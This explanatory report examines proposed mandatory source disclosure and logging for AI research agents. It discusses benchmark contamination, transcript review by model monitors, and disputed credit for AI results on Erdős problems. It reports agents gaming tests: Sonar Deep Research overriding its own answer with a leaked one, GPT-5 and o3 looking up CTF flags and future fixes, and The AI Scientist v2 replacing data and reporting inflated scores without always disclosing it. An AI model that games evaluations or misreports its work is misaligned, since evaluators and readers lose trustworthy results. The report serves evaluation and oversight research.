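# Mandatory source disclosure by AI research agents

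## What a disclosure rule would require of a research agent

Mandatory source disclosure is a proposed rule that would require AI research agents to cite every source they retrieve when they search the web, read papers or copy code. A separate log would record each search and page load, so that readers could compare the citations with what the agent opened. The rule is meant to show whether an agent looked up an answer it should have worked out, and to credit the people whose results it reused.

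A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps by itself, such as searching, reading, coding and running experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it completes at least one stage of research and chooses its own next step within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that answers single prompts while a person decides what to do next.

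The language model inside an agent only produces output, mostly text, so it needs tool calls to do anything else. A tool call is one request by the agent to something outside the model, such as a search, a page load or a command. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard from an open-source project on how software reports its own activity, describes an agent as a model that has access to such tools and can plan and carry out a task on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical assignment. Someone asks how the length of the warm-up phase affects one method of training language models, and the agent has to search the literature, form a hypothesis, write and run the training scripts, retry the failed runs and write the report.

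### One run and its three records

The following example is of the same kind, but its names and numbers are fictional. A company gives an agent a script that trains a small language model and asks it to lower the model's error without using more computing time. The agent runs a dozen searches and opens 40 pages, most of which don't help. In one of them, a paper, Okafor and Lindqvist recommend reducing the size of the training steps linearly to zero near the end of training. In another, a blog post, a programmer recommends averaging the last few saved versions of the model instead of keeping only the final one. The agent combines the two ideas, tries eleven settings and reports that "a new end-of-training procedure" cuts the error by 3%.

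The 3% may be real, but the word "new" is questionable, and how much a reader can find out about whether it is justified depends on which records of the run exist.

The most familiar record is a reference list. Its entry for the paper would look like this:

> Okafor, R. and Lindqvist, M. (2025). Straight-line decay for short training runs.

A reader learns from an entry in a reference list only that the paper exists and that the agent thought it worth listing. The entry looks the same whether the paper supplied the central idea or a passing remark in the introduction, and the agent could have written it without opening the paper.

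A statement of what the agent took from each source is more useful:

> The agent took the straight-line decay of the step size from Okafor and Lindqvist (2025) and moved its starting point from 80% to 70% of the run. The averaging step does not come from this paper.

This is full source disclosure, in which the agent states which sources it retrieved and what it took from each. It lets a reader see that the agent's contribution was a combination of two known ideas and an adjusted starting point. But the statement is still a self-report, and agents' self-reports are not always accurate.

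That is why the rule also needs a log, the record of the agent's tool calls and what they returned. An entry might read:

> Call 212 used the "open page" function on the address of Okafor and Lindqvist (2025), the third result of the search "learning rate decay short training runs" (call 211). It started at 14:02:11 and completed at 14:02:13. The result was the full text as returned, 61,480 bytes, with no truncation or error.

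Existing software already has most of these fields. *inspect_ai.event*, part of the reference manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists an identifier, a function, arguments, a result, a note of any truncation, an error field and a completion time for each tool call. OpenTelemetry has standard names for a call's identifier, arguments and result.

Developers are most likely to leave out or shorten the result field. Yet if the blogger rewrites the post next month, only a stored copy will show what the agent read. The UK AISI software cuts the output of commands and file reads to 100 lines in its separate record of activity in the sandbox, the closed-off computer where an agent works. OpenTelemetry records the messages a model receives only if a developer switches this on. A log with addresses and no content would show that the agent opened the blog post, but not whether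 the averaging trick was on the page that day.

Under the rule, a log must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a careful system in which the agent instead keeps its own records. They are append-only, include the request, response and cost of each call to an outside service, and come with a list of digital fingerprints that would expose a later change to any file. This protects well against later tampering, but fingerprints cannot expose a call that the agent never recorded. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a read-only setting that prevents an auditing program from altering the research under review. The program can read and search the files of a run but has no tools for writing, editing or fetching web pages. A disclosure rule needs to protect the log from the agent in the same way.

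*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the general principle auditability, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during the run and afterwards. Its guidance calls for tamper-evident logs that capture tool calls, their parameters and their outputs. It also calls for the logs to capture how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, which is much harder because software that sits between the agent and the web can copy everything that comes in but cannot observe what the model did with it.

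A research agent may need to provide a disclosure statement even when its log is detailed. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) supports keeping logs, arguing that developers should document the whole workflow because reviewers of AI-generated research cannot detect many methodological problems from the final paper alone. Raw logs would not meet the standard in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which defines a research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). Reviewers may work from the agent's outputs, a structured record of where each claim came from, and the cited sources, but the system fails if they have to piece the reasoning together from logs by hand.

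In the invented run, the statement points a reviewer to two pages, and the reviewer needs perhaps ten minutes to check in the log that both contain the ideas in question. Finding something the statement leaves out takes longer, because a person or a program has to go through the other 38 pages.

*Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that logs with exact copies can retain sensitive text or identifiers that link back to people, and calls for access controls and limits on what the log collects and how long anyone keeps it. If one of the 40 pages had been a colleague's unpublished draft on the company's server, the log would now hold a second copy of it.

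### Audit and credit

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for recording where data and documents come from, says in its introduction that people need such records to decide whether to trust information and to credit its originators when they reuse it. A disclosure rule for research agents has the same two purposes, audit (did the agent look the answer up?) and credit (whose result is this?).

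Graders do most of the auditing. A grader is the person or program that scores an agent's work. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, covers graders that are ordinary code, language models, or humans. Graders check for answer lookups, in which the agent finds the solution to its task instead of working it out. If the agent reports this in its submission, it is a disclosed lookup. Using an earlier result without mentioning it is hidden reuse. When a lookup is known, the grader can apply a discount, which is a deduction from the full score for the help the lookup gave.

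Penalising reading may seem odd, because a scientist who spends a month deriving a result already in print has wasted that month. The company in the invented run would likewise be annoyed with an agent that never searched. The usual tests of research agents also reward good searching. Anthropic recommends checking that retrieved sources are authoritative and support an agent's claims, and mentions BrowseComp, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that consists entirely of finding obscure facts on the open web.

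Now suppose that an evaluator sets the same task to learn whether the agent can think of improvements unaided, hoping to predict how it would do on problems that nobody has solved. The agent makes the same 40 page loads, submits the same procedure and gets the same 3%. The score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted, because it reflects the agent's ability to find and combine published ideas, which is a poor guide to how it would do on unsolved problems. This is a practical concern, since agents do find benchmark answers online. Disclosure lets the grader interpret the score correctly, but nobody knows what the agent would have done without the two pages.

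Priority is the credit due to whoever first established a result. Okafor and Lindqvist have it for the decay, the blogger may have it for the averaging, and the company has it at most for the combination, provided nobody published that earlier. The log cannot rule out earlier publication, because it covers only what the agent opened. Someone may have described the same combination on a page that none of the dozen searches found, and that person would still have priority.

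A record can be adequate for audit but not for credit, or the reverse. A complete log in a locked archive lets an auditor establish exactly what happened but gives the blogger no recognition. An acknowledgement at the top of the submission credits the blogger, but an auditor cannot tell from it what else the agent read. The order of events also matters more for audit than for credit. If the agent found the blog post only after finishing its procedure, the times in the log would show that it had not looked the procedure up there, but the blogger would still have a claim to priority.

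### Retrieved sources and used sources

A retrieved source is any page, paper, file or dataset that a tool call returned to the agent. A used source is a retrieved source that changed what the agent did or concluded. In the invented run, the agent retrieved 40 sources and seems at first to have used two.

W3C's standard makes the same distinction in different terms, using an example from painting. If an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the artist's activity "used" the paint, but the painting does not "derive" from it, because derivation requires some influence on the product. Opening a page is therefore closer to the standard's "use", and what this report calls a used source is closer to its "derivation". The standard does not specify how to establish that influence occurred. That gap has been tolerable since 2013 for people describing their own datasets, but it is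 more awkward in a rule that agents must obey and graders must enforce.

A rule to "cite everything retrieved" requires no judgement about which sources influenced the answer. Commercial search tools already produce the necessary list. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation describes a field that lists every address the model consulted, while the citations in the text cover only the most relevant ones. xAI's *Citations* describes a similar list, which the software compiles from successful tool calls and returns by default. It includes pages that the agent examined and found irrelevant. To check compliance, a grader only has to compare the agent's list with the log.

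If an agent must cite every page it opened, its report becomes harder to use. When only two of 40 pages mattered, readers will struggle to find them, and the other 38 get citations they didn't earn. Errors also become harder to catch. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces citation errors in research agents, notes that crediting a sentence with every source its writer had at hand makes a check more likely to find support and less likely to catch a wrong citation. With 40 sources cited for a claim, at least one will probably seem to support it. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether search results count as sources. A dozen searches with ten results each return 120 titles and excerpts, and an agent can pick up an idea from an excerpt without opening the page.

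"Cite everything used" gives readers a short list and credits the right sources, but in practice the agent has to decide which sources counted. The citations that xAI places inside an answer already work this way. The model decides when and where to cite, and according to the documentation, some answers may have no citations at all. Even an agent with nothing to hide can get this wrong. Suppose the agent never tried a third technique because it read on one of the other 38 pages that the technique had failed. That page changed what the agent did, so it is a used source, but an agent that writes its statement by looking over the finished procedure will leave it out because the procedure contains no trace of it. Disclosure is faithful if it names all the sources the agent used and claims use of no others, so padding the list is as much a failure as omitting a source.

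The rules can work together if the log contains the full list for auditors and the submission includes an account, for readers, of what the agent took. For most of the 40 pages, the honest entry in that account is "nothing". Neither rule covers model memory, which is what a model learned in training and can reproduce without a tool call. If the paper by Okafor and Lindqvist was in the training data, the agent could propose their decay in its first minute. Its log would be empty and its list of retrieved sources would be truthful, but Okafor and Lindqvist would get no mention.

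Disclosure has two alternatives. An evaluator can block access to the web or to particular sites, as the filter in OpenAI's search tool does for up to 100 domains, but this also blocks legitimate reading. Or a grader can judge only the result and ignore how the agent reached it, which works well when the task is to book a flight but leaves the questions of audit and credit unresolved.

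## Benchmark answers that agents found online

Public benchmarks are easy to find on the web, and so are many of their answers. In August 2025, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests AI models, measured how often search agents came across those answers during a test. The title of their paper, *Search-Time Data Contamination*, is their term for cases in which an agent's search returns material derived from the test itself. An answer found this way comes through a tool call, so a log can record it, unlike an answer the model has memorized.

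The team looked for one kind of leak, copies of benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. It ran three agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions. Each agent answered the GPQA questions four times. Perplexity's agents suited the experiment because testers can block or allow particular sites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

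A short program then searched the addresses in the logs. It flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, such as "gpqa", or "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. This check misses copies posted elsewhere, such as on a blog. It could also flag a question by mistake if the agent opened a sports dataset with "athlete" in its address, because that word contains "hle".

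The program flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam for all three agents. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face have restricted access, but other users had re-uploaded the questions and answers without the restriction. Some had also removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers keep a test out of their training data.

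The agents often named the dataset in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In one case Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, saw that it differed from the one in the dataset, and submitted the dataset's answer instead. The graders compared only the final answer with the key, so a copied answer earned the same mark as one the agent had worked out.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Pro over 10 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies on Hugging Face helped.

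The effect on the total score is small. If the 15% means percentage points, it comes to about 13 of Sonar Pro's 84 flagged questions in Humanity's Last Exam, or half a point on the whole benchmark. Han and colleagues argue that margins this small can matter at the top of a leaderboard, citing the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over its o4-mini. Half a point would not have closed that gap, but that figure covers only one site, Hugging Face. When the team restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages were helping too. Some of those pages may have been legitimate new research, and the date filter is unreliable for undated pages.

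### Three kinds of leak in medical tests

An address shows that an agent reached a site but not what it read there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, also checked the content of the pages, and they distinguish three kinds of leak:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address that points to a benchmark or a quiz site, whether or not the agent opens it.
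- *Question-context leakage*: a page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but no answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and its answer.

A list of suspicious address patterns catches the first kind. For the second, a program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the length of the question. For the third, a language model reads the page and reports a leak only if the exact question appears there with its answer, so a similar case about a patient of a different age does not count. On 160 questions that people had also labelled, the model caught 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, so its counts are probably a little low.

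The main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research, a publicly available agent that shows every search it runs and every page it opens, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. In the table below, the third column shows the number of questions for which the agent retrieved a page with the answer. The last column shows its score on the questions whose searches returned no suspicious addresses.

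| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Score, all questions | Score, no suspicious address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 (8%) | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 3 (2%) | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 40.6% | 37.6% |

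Wang and colleagues' main finding is that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to be the difference between 24.8% and 20.8% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and it deserves little weight. The agent retrieved the answers to only three of those questions, which are worth two percentage points. The other two points would have to come from milder leaks, which did not reliably help on the other benchmarks.

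The comparison also assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard, which the MedMCQA results give reason to doubt. MedMCQA has by far the most leaked answers, yet the agent did worse on the full set than on the questions without a suspicious address. Hard questions probably lead to longer searches, which turn up more quiz sites. The agent got 481 of the 507 leaked MedMCQA questions right, but nobody ran them again with the leaking pages blocked, so the true inflation could be well below 4% or above it.

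The step-by-step records are more convincing. Agents often write down a provisional answer while they search. On MedMCQA, this answer was right 19% of the time just before the agent retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time just after. On MedQA, the share rose from 8% to 90%. Both increases are overstated because the researchers counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong. They also statistically modeled how soon agents reached a correct answer. After an explicit answer leak, agents reached one at 2.2 to 8.9 times the usual rate, depending on the benchmark. After a suspicious web address alone, they were slower than usual on five of the six benchmarks.

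A leaked answer can also make almost no difference. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all of the questions without opening a page, either by reasoning or from model memory. A reader could not tell from the score that more than half the test was on the open web. Under a disclosure rule, the leaked pages would count as retrieved sources in all 60 cases, but they could have determined the answer in only a few.

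### Reviewing transcripts at CAISI and Anthropic

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched transcripts it had collected for other purposes and published the results in December 2025. A transcript is a log that also contains the messages the model wrote.

One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. The solver has to recover a secret string called a flag. People often post walkthroughs online after a competition. CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding a walkthrough or the flag on the web, and one in which o3 did. It found no instances for nine other models, most of them older or weaker. Models made several attempts at some puzzles, so these counts do not convert directly into points.

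In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The maintainers have already fixed these bugs, so later versions of the code contain the solutions. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install software, and in two of 498 tasks o3 used it to look up the fix in a later version. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it would download the published change for "a lesson".

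CAISI calls this cheating, but its Cybench instructions had not prohibited models from looking up flags and walkthroughs. It has since added such rules. A disclosure rule would partly avoid this problem, because the agent would have to name any walkthrough it used, whether or not the instructions prohibited it.

People cannot read thousands of long transcripts, and spot checks tend to miss rare behaviour, so CAISI had language models read the transcripts first, as described in its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The first versions of the tool were deliberately oversensitive, and some flagged every internet search. The models gave the number of each suspicious message, staff read those passages, and CAISI then tightened the criteria to reduce false alarms. Several models judged each transcript independently. When they disagreed, the criteria were usually worth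 clarifying. The final tool still combines their scores because a single model occasionally makes mistakes.

The reviewing models also needed the intended solution. Cybench puzzles can hide the flag in many places, so an agent that finds it in a file may have solved the puzzle as intended or may have benefited from an accident of the test setup. CAISI once left a flag in a configuration file by mistake, and agents found it there without using the web. When the reviewing models had only the transcript, they flagged legitimate solutions. They became much more reliable once CAISI gave them the puzzle authors' write-ups and told them whether the attempt had succeeded.

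The same method is hard to use on real research because open problems, unlike benchmarks, don't come with a solution. A reviewer therefore can't check whether the agent used the intended approach. The reviewer can still compare the log with the agent's account of what it did, and a disclosure statement would at least provide that account.

CAISI had people confirm every success it counted, but it warns that the tool may have missed others and does not estimate how many. Failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. CAISI later worked with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on joint guidance, which covers everything from preparing the logs to checking the reviewing tool. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* also refers readers to Inspect Scout, a free program for analyzing transcripts.

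Anthropic's corrections to its own scores show that a first review can miss cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally reported a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for a group of cooperating agents. BrowseComp's 1,266 problems are meant to be solved by searching the web, so a solution is unintended only if the agent takes the answer from a leak instead of following the clues. An improved detection program later flagged 11 unintended solutions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 problems again, and the agents still solved eight. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the score to 86.57%.

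The same update corrected the best single-agent score, for which the new program had flagged three more cases. Anthropic marked all three as wrong instead of repeating the problems. If it had also marked the group's 11 problems as wrong, the group's score would have fallen to 85.94%. The choice between repeating problems and marking them wrong therefore affected the group's score by 0.63 points, more than the published correction of 0.24 points. In February, Anthropic had also lowered its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three cases that its earlier program had missed.

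### Faults that do not show in the finished paper

Benchmark answers are a simple case because the grader has an answer key. Research agents write papers, which may have faults unrelated to any looked-up answer. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which calls for complete workflow records, tested how much such records help a reviewer.

The researchers first gave two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, a classification task that they had invented so that no solution could be online. In some runs they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should have scored no higher than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. The records showed that in those runs the agent had replaced the data with its own or used only part of it, and its papers did not always mention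 this. The researchers had expected a score this high to mean instead that the agent had trained on the test data.

They then built a set of 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The faults were training on test data, choosing convenient benchmarks, misusing measures of success, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test result. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed the projects. It judged 51.4% of them correctly when given only the paper, about as well as random guessing, and 74.0% when also given the log and the code.

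| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Reporting only the best test result | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The biggest improvement was in detecting training on test data, but neither agent had done this in the earlier experiment. The researchers planted the fault by changing the code and altering the logs to match, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than one an agent commits by itself. Human reviewers also may not gain as much, since an expert might learn more from the paper alone and have less patience with the log.

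Even with all the records, the reviewer flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. That error rate is tolerable if a person checks each flag, as at CAISI, but not if a journal rejects flagged papers automatically. None of the four faults is hidden reuse, so the experiment is stronger evidence for keeping logs in general than for disclosing sources.

### Blocking access instead

This reviewing would be unnecessary if agents could not reach the answers. CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. Offline testing is sensible for SWE-bench Verified because an agent can fix the bugs with the files it already has, and a programmer facing a new bug has no future version of the code to consult. In CAISI's cybersecurity tests, agents may install software and visit a short list of approved sites.

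*BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents that people have verified. Its main purpose is fair comparison, since web search services change without notice and evaluators can't see how they work. GPT-5's score rose from 55.9% with BM25, a standard method of matching keywords, to 70.1% with a search tool based on a language model. On the live web, an evaluator could easily mistake such a difference between search tools for a difference between agents.

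The fixed collection in *BrowseComp-Plus* also helps with leaked answers, because an evaluator can inspect every document in advance, although the paper does not give leaked answers as a reason for leaving the live web. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that all agents search the same closed environment. But a closed collection keeps answers out only if the test did not come from the same documents. In their results, Valyu Deep Research, which relies on curated sources, retrieved no leaked answers on MedQA but many on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a database that Valyu can search.

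The objection to blocking is that it also prevents legitimate uses of the internet. In CAISI's transcripts, agents most often used the internet to install software. They also consulted manuals, and in cryptography puzzles they used FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors. CAISI counts these lookups as legitimate, even though they spare the agent from working out the factors itself. A filter that blocks addresses cannot make such distinctions unless someone has already classified each site.

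In Scale AI's experiment, Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered its score slightly. Some of the remaining gain may come from leaks on other sites. Nobody has measured how much, but it seems unlikely to be most of it. An evaluator who blocks the whole web therefore removes far more than the leaks, and ends up testing an agent that nobody would use for research and that has no web pages to disclose.

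Blocking individual sites restricts agents less, but someone has to know which ones to block. Anthropic's blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam has fewer than 30 patterns, which cover several homework sites, the benchmark's own paper, one discussion thread and one post on X. Someone would have to see that the post leaks something before thinking to block it, and the obvious way to find out is to read transcripts. The list also blocks all of Hugging Face, where an agent doing AI research would have good reasons to read about models.

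For most research tasks, it is therefore better to block known leaks, leave the rest of the web open and keep the log. Blocking the whole web makes sense for the smaller group of tasks that an agent can complete without reading and whose answers are known to be online.

### The cost of logs and the risk of sharing them

Reviewing logs is affordable at this scale, since the whole study by Wang and colleagues cost $858. They spent $384 on running Tongyi Deep Research and $221 on the model that judged the results, so the review added more than half to the cost of the main experiment. Gemini Deep Research alone cost $200 for a small sample, which is why the researchers tested the commercial agents on no more than 200 questions in total.

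Besides cost, limited records made the commercial agents hard to study. Their makers release the final answer, a summary and the addresses of the pages visited, but not the full sequence of searches. The researchers therefore had to match the questions against the visited pages and confirm each leak by hand. They could tell that Gemini had visited a page with the answer, but not at which step, or whether it changed its answer afterwards.

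CAISI says commercial secrecy may prevent evaluators from sharing transcripts. The test itself may also be confidential. A transcript of an agent solving a private problem contains the problem and often the solution, so publishing it spoils the test for later agents.

Public benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. Han and colleagues warn that published search logs spread test questions beyond their original source, and that with millions of test queries, even small leaks shorten a benchmark's useful life. They still published their complete logs so that others could check the results, but redacted the agent's reasoning and the answer in an example they printed. CAISI faces the same conflict over the write-ups that its reviewing models need, and suggests that benchmark makers could release them only on request.

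But publication has benefits. The SWE-bench leaderboard hosts the logs of its agents. When users discovered that agents could find future fixes in the history stored with the code, they could check those logs to see which results this had affected. CAISI itself learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they were running the benchmark without internet access, which the benchmark's documentation had not made clear.

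Han and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot publish everything release a summary of each run. A summary would protect trade secrets, but it would be another self-report that outsiders could not check against the original. CAISI suggests releasing the transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest private. This works for common problems, such as a badly worded instruction, but poorly for rare lookups. CAISI found two cases in 498 tasks for o3, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would miss both about four times out of five.

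## Disputed credit for AI findings in mathematics and biology

When an AI company announces a discovery that somebody had already made, the original discoverer is often the first to notice. The arguments that follow tend to confuse whether the result is new to the agent with whether it is new to the world. A result is new to the agent if the agent worked it out without taking it from a source or from model memory, and new to the world if nobody had established it before. A log helps to show whether a result is new to the agent, but priority depends on whether it is new to the world.

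### What "open" means on a list of problems

Many of the disputes in mathematics go back to a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize attached. The English mathematician Thomas Bloom started the site in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he built it for his own use and that AI companies later realised it could serve as a benchmark.

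Nobody is sure which of the benchmark's problems are unsolved. Bloom marks each one "open" or "solved", but "open" means only that he does not know of a solution, The Decoder reported. Between January 2024 and August 2025 he changed 111 problems to "solved", including some that mathematicians had solved years earlier.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

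GPT-5 would have satisfied a disclosure rule here, since it produced references. The false claim came from a person summarising the work. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) included an account of the same episode by Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, which describes the achievement as finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten more. Finding old solutions is useful as long as nobody calls them new, because, as Sellke and Sawhney point out, mathematicians had wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

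The next false alarm involved an actual proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which he believed to be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

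Barreto and Price had learned to present problems to the model as easier than they were, because it made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. An agent given an open problem as a routine exercise has little reason to check who solved it first, so the people running it have to check.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind gave all 700 problems marked open on the list to Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). A program discarded the answers that looked wrong, and human experts then checked the rest for correctness and novelty.

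The team obtained results on 13 problems, under 2% of the total. In the revised version of 5 February, a week after the first, it counts five as seemingly new solutions and eight as already answered in the literature. By August, Quanta Magazine put the split at four and nine. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

Even the successes can only be called seemingly new. Problem 1040 has two parts. Aletheia answered one with a simple example that the team could not find in print, though a search cannot prove that nobody had published it. For the other part, the agent cited a published paper as settling the question, but the paper did so only under extra assumptions. The team left that part out. A check that only compared the agent's citations with its log would have missed the error, because the paper was real and the agent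 had misdescribed its result.

The most useful cases for a disclosure rule are those the team calls independent rediscoveries. In each, Aletheia produced a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one. The team then checked the agent's logs.

| Problem | Earlier work | What the team could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team | No sign in the logs that the agent took the solution from there |
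| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | The agent did not open the post |
| 935 | A comment on another problem's page, November 2025 | The agent did not open the page, and the comment is later than the base model's knowledge cutoff |
| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | The agent did not open the paper, but mentioned its sequel many times |

Problem 397 shows how little a matching proof can tell us. Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of 2m, so that C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of such numbers equal without using any number twice. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards

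C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

For k = 3, this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). C(x) is always 2(2x − 1)/x times C(x − 1), so C(50) is exactly 3.96 times C(49). Dividing both sides by C(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, and both equal 5,544. The general proof uses the same cancellation but keeps k as a variable.

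After Aletheia, people using GPT-5.2 Pro also found the solution. It later emerged that the Chinese test question was essentially identical, and that a forum commenter had called it too easy in 2012. Strong school students can solve the problem in an exam, so a capable model could well solve it from scratch. But a model could also have read the solution during training, and the formula and the log would be the same in either case.

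Formal verification does not reveal that a proof is fourteen years old either, because it checks only whether the proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* mentions that Aristotle, a program from the startup Harmonic, had converted GPT-5.2's proofs of Erdős problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues give all the credit for the four rediscovered results to the earlier mathematicians. They still list them separately from results that Aletheia simply found in the literature, because they suggest more about what it can do. But they warn that the solutions could have been in the model's training data, and that they would have no way to detect this. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that the model reproduces somebody's result from its training and nothing in its written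 reasoning points to the source. The word "subconscious" distinguishes this from an agent opening a paper and hiding that it did so, and should not be taken as a claim about the model's inner life.

The team's suspicion is strongest for Problem 1089, which asks how many points are needed in d-dimensional space to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, the corners of an equilateral triangle have only one distance between them, but any four points have at least two. Aletheia worked out how the required number grows as d increases. Bannai and Bannai had already settled the question in a remark in their 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked it. The agent never opened that paper, but it cited the 1983 sequel, which the two wrote with a third author, and repeatedly returned to the sequel in its reasoning. The two papers have nearly identical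 bibliographic details, and the team calls Aletheia's solution a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism.

That seems a fair guess, though there is also an innocent explanation. The agent took an upper bound from the sequel and said so, and someone who knows that bound may not need the earlier remark to finish the argument. The log contains no source other than the 1983 paper, so a disclosure statement naming that paper would have been faithful by the definition used so far. It would still have given Bannai and Bannai no credit for the result they had in 1981.

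Problem 935, which concerns repeated prime factors in runs of consecutive numbers, is the best evidence that rediscovery happens without copying. After the team posted its paper, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that the problem was almost the same as part of Problem 367, and that Aletheia had used the construction he had posted there on 20 November 2025. The construction starts from the equation x² − 8y² = 1, whose solutions give pairs of neighbouring numbers, such as 8 and 9, in which every prime factor is repeated. The team checked the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened that page. It also noted that the base model's training data ended before van Doorn's comment appeared.

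Neither check would have been enough alone, because the log rules out only a lookup during the run, and the dates rule out only recall of the comment from the base model's training. Later stages of training could in principle add newer material, and the team's own warning about leaks covers those stages too. Still, by the team's account, the argument is at the level of a graduate exercise and well known to experts, so it would not be surprising if two people, or a person and a program, found it independently. The agent probably did find the result independently, though van Doorn found it first.

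### OpenAI's results of August to October 2026

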